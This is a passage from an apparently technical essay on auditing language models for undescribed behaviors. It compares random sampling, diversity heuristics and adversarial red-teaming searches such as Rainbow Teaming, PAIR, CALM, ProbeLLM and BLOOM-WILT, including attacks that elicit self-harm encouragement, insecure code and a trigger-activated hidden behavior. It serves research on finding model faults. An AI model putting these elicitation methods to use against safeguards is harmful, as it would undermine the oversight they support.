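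The plain replies score 100% with the first model and 25% with the second, and none of them mentions goblins. The last set scores 100% with both models but misses 12 of the 16 combinations. If a fault appears in only one combination and the auditor pairs topics and styles at random, this set has a three in four chance of missing it.

Embedding models made for search probably behave more like the first model, because people usually search by subject. Such a model would place a programming answer that mentions a goblin near other programming answers. An auditor could make differences in style stand out by clustering the replies to a single prompt, since they share a topic.

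### Using coverage to find gaps

The recent experiments on neural networks don't show whether any of these measures helps to find unfamiliar behaviors in a chatbot. Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers from older models, and Vekariya and colleagues counted misclassified images. Researchers could test the measures directly with the design that Chen and colleagues used for software. They would take a language model with several known faults, choose one set of samples for coverage and another at random, and spend the same amount on each. They would then compare how many different faults the two sets revealed.

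Inozemtseva and Holmes advise software developers to use coverage to find neglected parts of a program, but not to set a coverage score as a target. This advice seems sensible for auditors too. An auditor who finds that the sample has no prompts in Swahili, or none under the "Nerdy" personality, knows what to try next. If the sample includes both, the auditor still has to check whether it has enough of each to show a rare behavior.

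## Spreading the samples apart

A coverage score shows where a sample has gaps so that the auditor can fill them. A diversity heuristic is meant to prevent gaps by favoring inputs or outputs unlike those already collected, whereas random sampling keeps drawing common requests. Software testers have argued for years about whether such heuristics save any time, and the evidence from language models is mixed.

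### Adaptive random testing

Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, proposed a simple way to keep tests apart:

1. Run one test chosen at random.
2. Draw some new candidates at random, usually ten, without running them.
3. Measure the distance from each candidate to every test already run, and note the shortest.
4. Run the candidate whose shortest distance is the largest.
5. Repeat from the second step until a test fails.

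Suppose a program takes two numbers between 0 and 10 and should check whether their sum is more than 4, but a typing error makes it check for more than 3. The program gives the wrong answer only when the sum is above 3 and at most 4. On a graph of all possible inputs, these failures form a narrow diagonal strip. If the input (2.2, 2.2) passes, (2.1, 2.1) is a poor next test because it is so close that it will probably pass too.

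The method therefore assumes that failing inputs lie close together, in a strip or a block. If they are isolated points scattered over the whole graph, a passing test is no evidence about nearby inputs, and spreading the tests apart helps little.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on 12 small numerical programs with seeded errors. It reduced the average number of tests before the first failure by 1% to 52%, and by at least a third in nine of the programs. In the best case, the average fell from 1,431 tests to 686.

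The drawback is the number of comparisons. With k candidates each time, choosing the second test takes k comparisons, choosing the third takes 2k, and so on. For n tests, the total is

k·n(n − 1)/2

With ten candidates, 1,000 tests take about 5 million comparisons and 100,000 tests take about 50 billion.

### The dispute over the cost

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with small deliberate errors and concluded that adaptive random testing is of little use in most situations. In their most striking example, a program that classifies triangles had an error that about 1 in 66,000 inputs reveals. According to *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2025), the two methods needed about the same number of tests to find the error, but random testing took 10.3 milliseconds on average and adaptive random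 testing took 47.7 minutes, mostly because of the distance calculations.

Arcuri and Briand also argued that earlier studies had made adaptive random testing look good by using errors that were easy to hit and by counting tests instead of time. With 15 to 50 tests, it did have a significantly better chance of finding a failure, but the chance was still low.

In *Testing insights*, Bertrand Meyer replied for a research group whose version of the method Arcuri and Briand had criticized. Meyer agreed that methods should be judged by total time. The group's version usually needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long on average to find the first fault, as the group had stressed in its own paper. But he rejected any conclusion drawn from seeded faults, because deliberately swapping a plus for a minus may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally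 to the original evidence for the method.

It also leaves the arithmetic of the cost untouched. Suppose that keeping tests apart halves the number needed, from 2n to n. This saves n runs of the program and adds k·n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so it saves time only if one run takes longer than

k(n − 1)/2

comparisons. For the triangle program, n is about 33,000, so a run would have to take as long as 165,000 comparisons, and classifying a triangle is much quicker than that.

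Language models, however, are slow enough that the time spent measuring distance is a weak objection for an auditor, provided that spreading the samples halves the number needed. For 100,000 samples and ten candidates, the limit is 500,000 comparisons. If comparing two embeddings takes a microsecond, that is half a second, and a reply of any length usually takes longer.

Biagiola and colleagues removed most of the cost for ordinary software too. A q-gram is a run of q consecutive symbols, so "abc" contains the 2-grams "ab" and "bc". Instead of comparing a candidate with every past test, they keep one running count of all the q-grams in those tests. They add each candidate's q-grams to the count in turn and calculate the entropy,

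H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of q-gram i in the total. Entropy is highest when all the q-grams are equally common, so the candidate that produces the highest value tends to contain the rarest material. For 100,000 tests, this takes about a million entropy calculations instead of 50 billion comparisons.

They tested it on a small palindrome checker with a seeded error and an artificial delay of 10 milliseconds per run. They could make the error easier or harder to hit by changing the maximum input length.

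| Share of inputs that fail | Tests, random | Tests, q-grams | Seconds, random | Seconds, q-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 121 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 985 | 171 | 13.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,462 | 1,200 | 616 | 40 |
| 1 in 66,225 | 58,398 | 4,826 | 6,038 | 2,521 |

Random testing was faster when failures were common and clearly slower when they were rare. Without the delay, it was faster at every failure rate.

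On six real web applications, the differences were smaller. After eight hours, the better q-gram version had covered 86% of the possible steps between pages, random testing 83%, and the original distance method 82%. The distance method took nearly 17 seconds to choose each test, so it ran fewer than a third as many. Biagiola and colleagues report that q-grams covered four times as many steps that no other method reached, but the actual numbers were small, at 1.7 steps per run compared with 0.4. They measured coverage and did not count faults.

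### Tests on language models

*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) applied the method to 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with a gap for the input. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, supplied 26 of them, and the Public Pool of Prompts supplied 20. Each template had a pool of inputs with correct answers, and a wrong answer from GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini counted as a failure. Orders for running the inputs were scored on how early they revealed failures. The best possible score is 100, and a random order scores about 50.

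They tried several measures of distance. The most successful was normalized compression distance, which treats two texts as similar if they take up little more space compressed together than one of them does compressed alone. Another compared sentence embeddings. The table shows four of the tasks and the average over all 46.

| Task | Compression distance | Embedding distance | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
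| Following directions | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Counting objects | 60.3 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Classifying encyclopedia entries | 51.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
| Reasoning about colored objects | 40.1 | 34.5 | 48.6 |
| Average of all 46 | 53.5 | 50.2 | 49.9 |

Compression distance improved the average by about 7%, but it did worse than a random order on 17 of the 46 tasks. Embedding distance made no significant difference overall, and on counting objects it greatly delayed finding the failures. Yoon and colleagues suggest that researchers might in future predict the best measure for each task. That would be difficult for an auditor who doesn't know what the failures look like.

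Another variant measured distance only from inputs the model had answered correctly, so that the search could stay near a failure. With compression distance, this helped on 32 of the 46 tasks, though the average gain was only about 1%. Finding several similar failures can help a developer or an auditor see what they have in common.

Unlike an untargeted auditor, Yoon and colleagues chose among existing inputs with known answers, so they could recognize every failure automatically. Their results show how quickly a method finds wrong answers, but provide little evidence about whether it finds unfamiliar behaviors.

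In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) also counted kinds of failure, in a larger experiment with over a million tests on chat models and car assistants. They described each test by features such as subject, politeness and spelling mistakes, and had a language model write a matching prompt. One method picked the features at random, and another spread the tests systematically over combinations of four features.

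On one assistant that controls a car's windows, lights and heating, the systematic method found between 1.6 and 3.2 times as many failures as random selection. But when Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and compared equal numbers from each method, the systematic method's failures covered 28% of the groups, while those from random selection covered 54%. Averaged over all five systems in the study, the systematic method covered 73% and random selection 78%. The best method that combined diversity with a score for bad output only matched random selection's 78%, although it found more failures in total.

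Random selection was competitive here partly because it drew evenly from lists of features, which spreads the samples much more than drawing from user prompts would. Once the samples are this spread out, choosing them more cleverly seems to add little variety.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that on code-analysis tasks, using 50 to 800 tests, sampling methods that account for diversity gave the most reliable estimates of a model's accuracy, while methods that target likely failures found failures sooner.

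### Do failures lie close together?

In the running example, only behavior B fits the assumption behind adaptive random testing, because all its failures are on one topic. Behavior A can appear anywhere, so a normal reply to one prompt is no reason to avoid similar prompts. The goblins partly fit the assumption, because they were concentrated under the "Nerdy" personality but also appeared outside it.

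*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) arranged prompts on a map by how indirect they were and how much authority the writer claimed. Harmful replies covered nearly all of the explored area for one model, but formed patches with safe areas in between for another. The pattern would probably also change if the map used other axes.

Randomness in the replies causes another problem. Half the replies on B's topic look normal. If the first prompt on that topic gets one of these, adaptive random testing will steer later prompts away from the topic that contains the fault. Drawing several replies to each prompt reduces this risk, but the same budget then covers fewer prompts.

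### Novelty search

Novelty search, which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, looks for new behavior instead of new inputs. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps the candidates that score best on some objective and makes altered copies of them. Novelty search keeps the candidates whose behavior is least like anything seen before. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the usual measure, which is the average distance to the k most similar behaviors:

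ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i)

Here μ_1 to μ_k are the behaviors nearest to x, and a high ρ means that x lies in a thinly explored area.

The argument for ignoring the objective is that objectives can mislead. A robot that earns points for getting closer to a maze's exit may get stuck in a dead end right beside it, because leaving the dead end would first lose points. A search for novelty soon leaves, since there is nothing new to do there. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) credits novelty search with overcoming this problem. In simulated robot tasks, *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) found that evolution toward an objective typically explored only a narrow range of behavior, while every version of novelty search explored more evenly.

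The argument applies strongly here because an auditor who can't describe the fault has no trustworthy objective. The auditor would embed the replies, pick out the most unusual ones, and send variations of the prompts that produced them. This could show that a single sighting of B is part of a pattern. If the auditor sends ten more prompts on the same topic, about five of the replies should show B again. Following up a sighting of A would help much less, because A is equally common near every prompt.

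But many new behaviors are useless. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) found that the version that explored most widely spent too much effort on unpromising behavior, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* warns that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. A language model is about as unrestricted as a domain can be, and meaningless prompts could produce an endless supply of different but uninteresting replies.

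As *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out, the results also depend on what counts as different, which a person has to decide. Standard measures of difference seem to work poorly for text. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether they could detect when solutions to math problems took different approaches. Measures that compare short word sequences or embeddings mostly picked up surface differences, and switching to another embedding model didn't help.

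### Automated Capability Discovery

Another option is to let a language model decide what is new. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a system in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject":

1. The scientist reads a random selection of earlier tasks from an archive and proposes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to score the answers.
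2. The system uses embeddings to find the most similar tasks in the archive. A model then judges whether the proposal is interestingly new compared with them, and the system discards it if not.
3. The subject attempts the task several times.
4. The task joins the archive. If the subject consistently succeeds, the system records a capability, and if it consistently fails, a failure.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. The tasks formed 25 clusters. Around a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end. In one failure, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 to the simple calculation (5 + 3) × 2 − 4.

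When Lu and colleagues checked the system against human judgments, people considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They judged 21.5% of the answers wrong, but the automated scoring caught only about a fifth of these, so an auditor who relied on it would miss most of the failures the system had found. The scoring's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.86, but that figure mainly reflects correct answers.

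The scoring also measures only whether the subject completed the task. An auditor who wanted to use the archive for untargeted sampling would need something else to check the replies for anything odd.

### Several generators

Lu and colleagues then replaced the scientist with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept GPT-4o as the subject. This produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. The tasks covered much of the same ground as GPT-4o's but also included stranger ones, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. In one of these tasks, GPT-4o was asked to make a cipher out of color words but used animal names. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientist models.

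Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* makes a similar case for ordinary fuzzing. A sophisticated fuzzer may run for millions of rounds until it seems to have found everything, and someone then finds many new bugs with five lines of Python. This suggests that the chance of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the program. If so, twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. Microsoft did not test this prediction. The reasoning also fits language models, because the probability of a behavior depends heavily on the source of the prompts.

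Suppose an auditor divides the 100,000 samples equally among ten generators, one of which is the collection of user prompts. If A is equally common in all of them, the auditor still sees it about 100 times. If only user prompts raise B's topic, the chance of seeing B drops from 92% to 22%. The auditor gains a 99% chance of seeing a behavior that never appears with user prompts but appears once in 2,000 samples from one of the other generators. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how different the generators are, since ten that all draw on the same ideas would add almost nothing.

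Changing the prompt may spread samples apart more than changing the model does. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) had several language models write tests for two web systems, using various prompting strategies. Changing the prompt produced about twice as much variety in the kinds of failure as changing the model. With the most structured prompt, every model triggered exactly the same kinds of failure. This fits earlier evidence that different models often produce the same ideas. However, this variety isn't always useful. In one of the most varied sets of results, one model triggered no failures.

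### Equal cells in the running example

The most direct way to spread samples is to divide the prompts into cells and take the same number from each. Suppose the auditor makes 2,000 topic cells and collects 50 responses in each, for the usual total of 100,000. If B's topic has its own cell, half of that cell's responses should show B, giving 25 sightings instead of the 2.5 expected from random sampling. As with random sampling, behavior A appears about 100 times and C never appears.

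The gain for B depends on how the auditor draws the cells. If B's topic shares a cell with others, and the 50 prompts follow the mix that users send within that cell, the results are as follows:

| Where B's topic falls | Cell's share of user prompts | Expected sightings of B | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a cell of its own | 1 in 20,000 | 25 | practically certain |
| In a cell of average size | 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
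| In a popular cell | 1 in 100 | 0.125 | 12% |
| In no cell | none | 0 | 0 |

In a cell of average size, B does exactly as well as under random sampling, but in a popular cell it does far worse, because random sampling would have taken 1,000 prompts there instead of 50.

An auditor with 2,000 cells can't give every topic its own cell if there are more than 2,000 topics. If users raised 20,000 topics equally often and the auditor picked 2,000 of them at random, the chance of seeing B would be 10%.

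Adaptive random testing could favor rare topics without any list. Ten candidates for each of the 100,000 samples would make a million user prompts, about 50 of them on B's topic. The method wouldn't choose all 50, because each one it runs makes the rest less distant, but running three would give an 88% chance of seeing B. However, the most distant prompts may well be pasted error logs or random characters, which would use up samples without revealing much.

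Even carefully drawn topics may not match the way models fail. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) clustered 1,253 difficult benchmark questions. Clustering them by their text left 45% outside any cluster, while clustering them mainly by which of 18 models got them wrong left out only 3%. Most of the resulting clusters mixed questions from different benchmarks. Saban concludes that which models fail a question is a better guide to the kind of failure than the question's wording. But an auditor can't use this pattern to look for an undescribed behavior, because it requires knowing which replies are failures.

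Saban also tested how well a small sample reveals which clusters a model is worst at. With 25 questions, dividing them equally among the clusters gave a ranking with almost no relation to the true one. With 50 questions, a method that guaranteed each cluster a few questions and allotted the rest by cluster size reached a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random sampling. With 500 questions, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.80. The test favors methods that use the clusters, since it ranks those same clusters, but the method's advantage over random sampling still nearly disappeared as the sample grew.

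An auditor who is unsure whether the cells fit can split the budget, drawing 50,000 samples at random and using the other 50,000 to draw 25 from each cell. The chance of seeing B is then at least 71%, however badly the cells fit. If B's topic has its own cell, the auditor can expect more than 12 sightings from that cell alone.

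## Diversity against adversarial search

Most methods for diversifying samples ignore whether a reply looks bad. An auditor could instead search more heavily wherever bad replies turn up. This works very well when somebody can describe the behavior. Otherwise, the search has no specific target and may even lead away from the behavior the auditor needs to find.

### From a place in the code to a judge's score

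Testers use directed greybox fuzzing to reproduce crashes, test patches and check warnings from tools that analyze code without running it, according to *MC2 Rigorous and Efficient Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2022). In each case, they already know which part of the program to reach. A typical directed fuzzer first calculates how many steps each block of code is from the target. It then creates more mutations of a seed input that came within two steps of the target than of one that came within ten, and an input that gets closer becomes a new seed.

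The counterpart for a language model is search guided by a judge's score. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model rates how strongly the reply shows the behavior. The attacker then revises the prompts that scored highest and tries again.

A judge's score is often a poorer guide for a search than the code distance used in fuzzing. A fuzzer calculates that distance from the program's structure, so it can do so even for code that no test has reached, whereas a judge can rate only the replies it gets. If a behavior appears either in full or not at all, every prompt scores zero until the behavior first appears. Until then, the search does no better than its method of picking prompts would do without the scores.

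Suppose a judge has a description of behavior B, and the search begins with 10,000 random user prompts. If B has no milder form, it has a 22% chance of appearing, the same as without a judge. But suppose a mild version appears in half the replies on a group of related topics, which together make up 1 in 1,000 prompts. The 10,000 samples should contain about five mild cases. B's own topic accounts for one in 20 prompts in that group, so another 200 prompts from the group would have a 99% chance of showing B itself. This search would need about 10,200 samples, while random sampling would need 120,000 for a 95% chance of finding B.

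### A score for badness in general

Without a description, the auditor has to ask the judge something broader, such as how harmful or inappropriate a reply is. This can still reveal unlisted failures, as long as the judge recognizes them as failures. OpenAI's automated audit picked out calculator hacking in roughly this way, but a broad question would probably have missed the goblins.

Optimizing such a score also makes failures that score low harder to find. Suppose 1% of the starting prompts bring out a familiar failure that the judge scores highly, and another 1% bring out an unfamiliar one that it scores like a normal reply. Each round, the search makes twice as many variations of a high-scoring prompt as of any other, and the variations behave like the originals. After ten rounds, about 91% of the prompts bring out the familiar failure, and less than 0.1% bring out the unfamiliar one.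 A prompt drawn at random from the original set would be about 11 times as likely to bring out the unfamiliar failure as one drawn from the final set.

Real searches don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes loss of diversity as a common problem when a method optimizes prompts toward an objective. It also points out that a search can exploit mistakes in a numerical score, and that the score can't guide the search any further once a prompt reaches the maximum.

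Their cybersecurity experiment shows how much a score can differ from human judgment. They searched for prompts that made four models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. An automatic evaluator rated every prompt in the final collections as successful. Human experts checked one collection for each model and agreed on 92% and 94% of the prompts for the two smallest models and 80% for each of the other two.

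### Many targets at once

Even if an auditor could describe every behavior, pursuing them one at a time might be slower than sampling at random. In *Random testing*, Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand (2012) used proofs and simulations to study how random testing scales with the number of targets, such as code branches to run or faults to reveal. Böhme and Paul cite this work for the finding that random testing scales better than pursuing targets one by one. A random tester in effect searches for all the targets in parallel, because any test may reach any of them.

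A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose there are k behaviors, each of which appears in a share p of random samples, and no sample shows more than one:

1. While j behaviors are still missing, the next sample shows one of them with probability j·p.
2. The expected wait for the next discovery is therefore 1/(j·p) samples.
3. Adding up the waits from j = k down to j = 1 gives the expected total for finding them all:

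(1/p) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)

The sum in brackets grows roughly like the logarithm of k. A directed search that needs d samples for each behavior takes k·d samples in total, which grows in proportion to k. The table assumes that each behavior appears in 1 of 10,000 random samples and that a directed search finds any one of them ten times as fast.

| Behaviors to find | Random sampling | One at a time |
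|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 29,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 52,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 75,000 | 1,000,000 |

Random sampling becomes the better method at 44 behaviors, but this result depends on the behaviors being about equally common. If just one of them appeared in one in a million samples, finding them all at random would take at least a million samples on average, no matter how many others there were.

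The advantage also comes from searching in parallel, which a directed method can do too. *Many Independent Objective (MIO) Algorithm for Test Suite Generation* (Arcuri, 2019) presents a search for programs with tens or hundreds of thousands of targets. The search keeps a separate group of promising tests for each target and spends more time on groups that have recently improved, so it spends little on targets that no test can reach. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) reports that this method reached more targets than random testing on artificial problems. *Testing with Fewer Resources* (2019) reports that methods that pursue many targets at once outperform those that take one at a time.

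These parallel methods still start from a list of targets. A fuzzer can take its list from the program's code, which contains every branch, including those nobody has thought about. An auditor has no such list of a model's behaviors, so only random sampling keeps its advantage for behaviors nobody has described.

### Optimizing for a described behavior

The best case for adversarial search comes from BLOOM-WILT, a 2026 extension of Bloom. Its auditor model, unlike Bloom's, uses the scores of earlier conversations to revise its strategy. BLOOM-WILT also changes how the target model picks its words. It combines the target's usual next-word probabilities with those the target would give if instructed to show the behavior being searched for, and it excludes words the target would hardly ever use on its own.

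The developers tested four small open models on eight behaviors, with 100 scenarios for each. BLOOM-WILT got higher scores than plain Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior. The table shows the results for one combination, encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B. The percentages are the judge's average rating as a share of the maximum, so 51% doesn't mean the behavior appeared in 51% of conversations.

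| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Plain Bloom, one attempt per scenario | 23.5% |
| Plain Bloom, best of several attempts | 51.0% |
| Revising the auditor's strategy | 66.2% |
| Changing the target's word choice | 99.5% |
| Both changes (BLOOM-WILT) | 100% |

Every method except the single attempt used the same amount of computation. Changing the word choice accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but it requires access to the probabilities of possible next words. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can get only the smaller gain from revising the strategy.

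The method also needs a description of the behavior, so it could not have discovered the goblin habit. The developers could include the habit among their eight behaviors because OpenAI had already described it. In one of their examples, a student asks for a rigorous explanation of the chemistry of browning food, and Llama-3.2-3B compares it to the social life of a goblin tribe. That model came out in 2024, before the goblins appeared in ChatGPT. The example shows that the method can get a model to mention goblins, but it is weak evidence that the model has a goblin habit.

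The developers addressed this concern by measuring how probable each word of a reply was under the unaltered model. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average was 56% with BLOOM-WILT and 51% with plain Bloom, so the replies were not made of unlikely words. However, a reply can consist mostly of predictable words and still depend on a few choices the model would rarely make. Five choices with a probability of 5% each would occur together about once in 3 million replies.

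A realistic example is useful even if nobody knows how common it is, because a developer can study it and train the model against it. This kind of search therefore fits naturally after discovery. If untargeted sampling produces an odd reply, the auditor can describe it and use the description to look for more.

### Keeping the best example in each cell

Some methods try to combine a score with variety. MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced, looks for the best solution in every part of a space instead of the best one overall:

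1. The user chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. For a walking robot, the features might be height and weight.
2. The algorithm starts with some random solutions and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
3. It picks a stored solution at random and changes it slightly.
4. It measures the features and the quality of the new version. If the matching cell is empty or holds something worse, the new version takes its place.
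5. It repeats from the third step.

The stored solutions are useful starting points, since a good solution for one cell may need only a small change to work in another. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue that the best solutions in different cells tend to have much in common. They also note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations.

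Samvelyan and colleagues adapted the algorithm to attack language models. Their main grid crosses ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning, with ten styles of attack, such as role play. In each round, a model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell, favoring cells whose current prompt is weak. A judge compares the target's replies to the new prompt and the old one, and the archive keeps the prompt that got the less safe reply. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts succeeded against a Llama 2 model and a Llama 3 model.

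Samvelyan and colleagues tested what the stepping stones contribute by using the same method to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. With stepping stones, the search filled 97% of the cells and reached an average quality score of 0.91. When it wrote every question from scratch, it filled 90% and reached 0.79.

A second experiment tested a rule that preserves variety more directly by discarding any new prompt worded too similarly to the prompt it came from. The rule discarded about 24% of new prompts. The experiment measured how much the wording of the stored prompts overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

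| | Successful prompts | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 92% | 0.42 |
| Without the rule | 99% | 0.79 |

Without the rule, the search reused the same highly effective prompts in many cells. Because all the cells were full, a coverage score would not have shown the problem. The rule lowered the success rate by seven percentage points, which an auditor looking for variety should readily accept. But less overlap in wording doesn't necessarily mean more kinds of behavior, and the experiment didn't count those.

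Samvelyan and colleagues also compared their method with PAIR, an attack that targets one harmful behavior at a time and revises its prompt after each reply. Both methods used the same model to write prompts for 100 described behaviors. According to one automatic classifier, the archive method elicited 41 of the behaviors and PAIR elicited 11. Under a stricter classifier, the archive method elicited 7 and PAIR elicited 1. This is consistent with the argument for searching in parallel, but the methods differ in other ways, and the exact numbers are doubtful because the two classifiers disagree so much.

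The grid is the main limitation for an untargeted audit, because its cells cover only the risks and styles somebody thought to list, and the goblins fit none of them. The rule for replacing prompts is also a problem, because if one prompt in a cell brings out an odd verbal habit and another brings out hate speech, the archive discards the first. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell, but each must still pass a minimum score. An auditor could drop the score and keep a few replies from every cell for closer reading, but that would be ordinary sampling by cell.

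### Rewarding curiosity

An attacker model can also learn to vary its prompts. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write prompts for larger models. Its reward had one part for achieving the auditor's goal and another for novelty, along with a penalty for moving too far from normal text. The novelty bonus for a token, meaning a word or part of a word, is

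1/√(P·ρ)

where P is how often the attacker currently uses similar tokens, and ρ is how often it has used them over the whole of its training. A token that is 100 times as rare on both measures earns 100 times the bonus. In practice, the method only estimates these frequencies. The bonus gives the attacker a reason to keep exploring before it has had any success, when the first part of the reward is still zero.

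In the main test, the attacker had to write an inoffensive phrase about a US senator that led the target to continue with offensive language. Zheng and colleagues compared the method with the same kind of training without the bonus, and with an earlier method that rewards variety between whole sentences. The new method outperformed both by more than 35% with GPT-2 as the target and by more than 50% with a Llama 3 model. The earlier method did worse than training without any reward for variety.

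Rewarding diversity can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the reward measures. Here it served a goal the auditor had already specified, which was to elicit a reply containing a word from a fixed list. The attacker also produced less varied output during training because it concentrated on whatever worked. A bonus for novel prompts doesn't make a search untargeted if the rest of the reward is for eliciting a known failure.

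### Alternating between exploring and following up

ProbeLLM makes the choice between looking elsewhere and following a lead part of the search itself. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, arrange test questions in two trees. In the global tree, a model sees representative examples of the questions so far and writes one on a different topic. In the local tree, it makes small changes to an existing question. At each step, the search picks the branch v with the highest value of

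(failures in v / visits to v) + β·√(ln N / visits to v)

where N is the number of visits to the branch above. The first term favors branches that have produced failures, the second favors branches the search has seldom tried, and β sets the balance between them.

Suppose β is 1, and one branch has produced three failures in ten visits and another has produced none in one visit. The first scores 0.79 and the second 1.55, so the search visits the second. If the next three visits there also produce no failures, the scores become 0.814 and 0.812, and the search returns to the first branch.

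Llama-3.1-8B incorrectly answered 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions, depending on the benchmark that supplied the first questions, and 35% to 46% of PAIR's. When Huang and colleagues grouped similar failures, 77% of PAIR's fit into no group, compared with 37% of ProbeLLM's. PAIR eventually got a wrong answer for about 90% to 99% of questions, but it was much less useful for finding recurring patterns.

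It is less clear how much of this comes from the global half. Huang and colleagues found no relationship between the error rate and the balance of the two halves. In the main experiment, the global share ranged from 27% to 82%. They conclude that the search adapts the balance to each model and benchmark, but the lack of correlation could also mean that the balance doesn't matter much. A more direct test would be to run each half alone on the same budget and count the groups of failures it finds.

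Searching near known failures helps only if failures lie near each other, and there is good evidence that factual errors do. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) started with 40 randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs and had a model write questions about them. They then repeatedly moved to paragraphs similar to those that had caused many errors. The error rate rose as the search went on. It averaged 38% over eight models, compared with 30% for an existing method that builds difficult tests topic by topic.

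Their method also found about 41 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery on the same budget. That comparison is less informative because one count is of paragraphs on which a model got most questions wrong, and the other is of failed tasks.

Both ProbeLLM and this method use questions with known answers. A correct answer that mentions a goblin would pass, and the search would treat nearby questions as unpromising. Huang and colleagues suggest that their method could work on open-ended questions with a suitable judge, but the search would then depend on what the judge recognizes.

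### Which search suits which behavior

The case for untargeted sampling gets stronger as the number of unknown behaviors grows. Proofs and simulations support this claim for software, but for language models it is an argument by analogy, because the experiments on attack methods measured success at prespecified goals. If the model in the running example had 50 behaviors like B, each on its own topic, a sample of 100,000 random user prompts would show about 46 of them. An auditor who knew the 50 topics could find even more with 250 prompts, but in an untargeted audit the topics are unknown.

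Whether failures cluster matters more once the first one has been found. As with novelty search, following up works for B but not for A. The evidence from Song and colleagues concerns factual errors, so it is only a guess that odd habits of style or conduct cluster in the same way, and the goblins did so only partly.

A score helps if the judge recognizes mild or partial cases, as BLOOM-WILT's results show for described behaviors. The claim that a score leads the search away from undescribed behaviors rests mostly on argument, though Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment with repeated prompts supports part of it. Such a search can still produce some undescribed behaviors. Behavior A, for example, appears whatever the topic, so even if an adversarial search spent all 100,000 samples trying to provoke hate speech, about 100 replies should still show A. The judge would ignore them, but an auditor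 who kept the transcripts could find them later.

The choice of strategy can also depend on the cost of a sample. ProbeLLM's questions cost up to about 10 cents each. If a plain sample costs a tenth of a cent to generate and check, a probe costs 100 times as much, and random sampling is the better choice for most of the audit under the limit that Böhme and Paul derived. Biagiola and colleagues found a similar pattern when testing web applications. Their q-gram methods were significantly more efficient than random testing on five of six applications early in the run, but the slower distance method lost its early lead as the run went on. Choosing each prompt carefully makes more sense when replies are expensive to generate and check.

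Direct evidence supports sampling ordinary use to find the failures that ordinary use brings out. In OpenAI's experiments, replayed conversations predicted the direction of large changes much more often than prompts selected for past failures did. But those experiments tested forecasts for listed categories, so they don't show which source reveals more unlisted ones. An auditor who expects the failures to resemble A or B should still begin with user prompts, and turn to a scored search once there is a behavior to describe.

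A search that varies only user messages cannot find behavior C, whether it is guided by a score or spreads its samples. Suppose the auditor can also write system prompts and has a list of 10,000 strings, one of which always triggers C. If the other strings have no effect, a score cannot help the auditor choose which to try next, so the auditor can only work through the list. Given a description of C, BLOOM-WILT might produce text that looks like C without the string, but the auditor would learn nothing about what triggers C.

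## Sampling from an altered model

The searches described so far change the prompts but not the model. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can instead send ordinary prompts to an altered copy. A behavior that normally needs a rare trigger may then appear without one. In the running example, this is the only way an auditor might see behavior C without guessing what the context has to contain.

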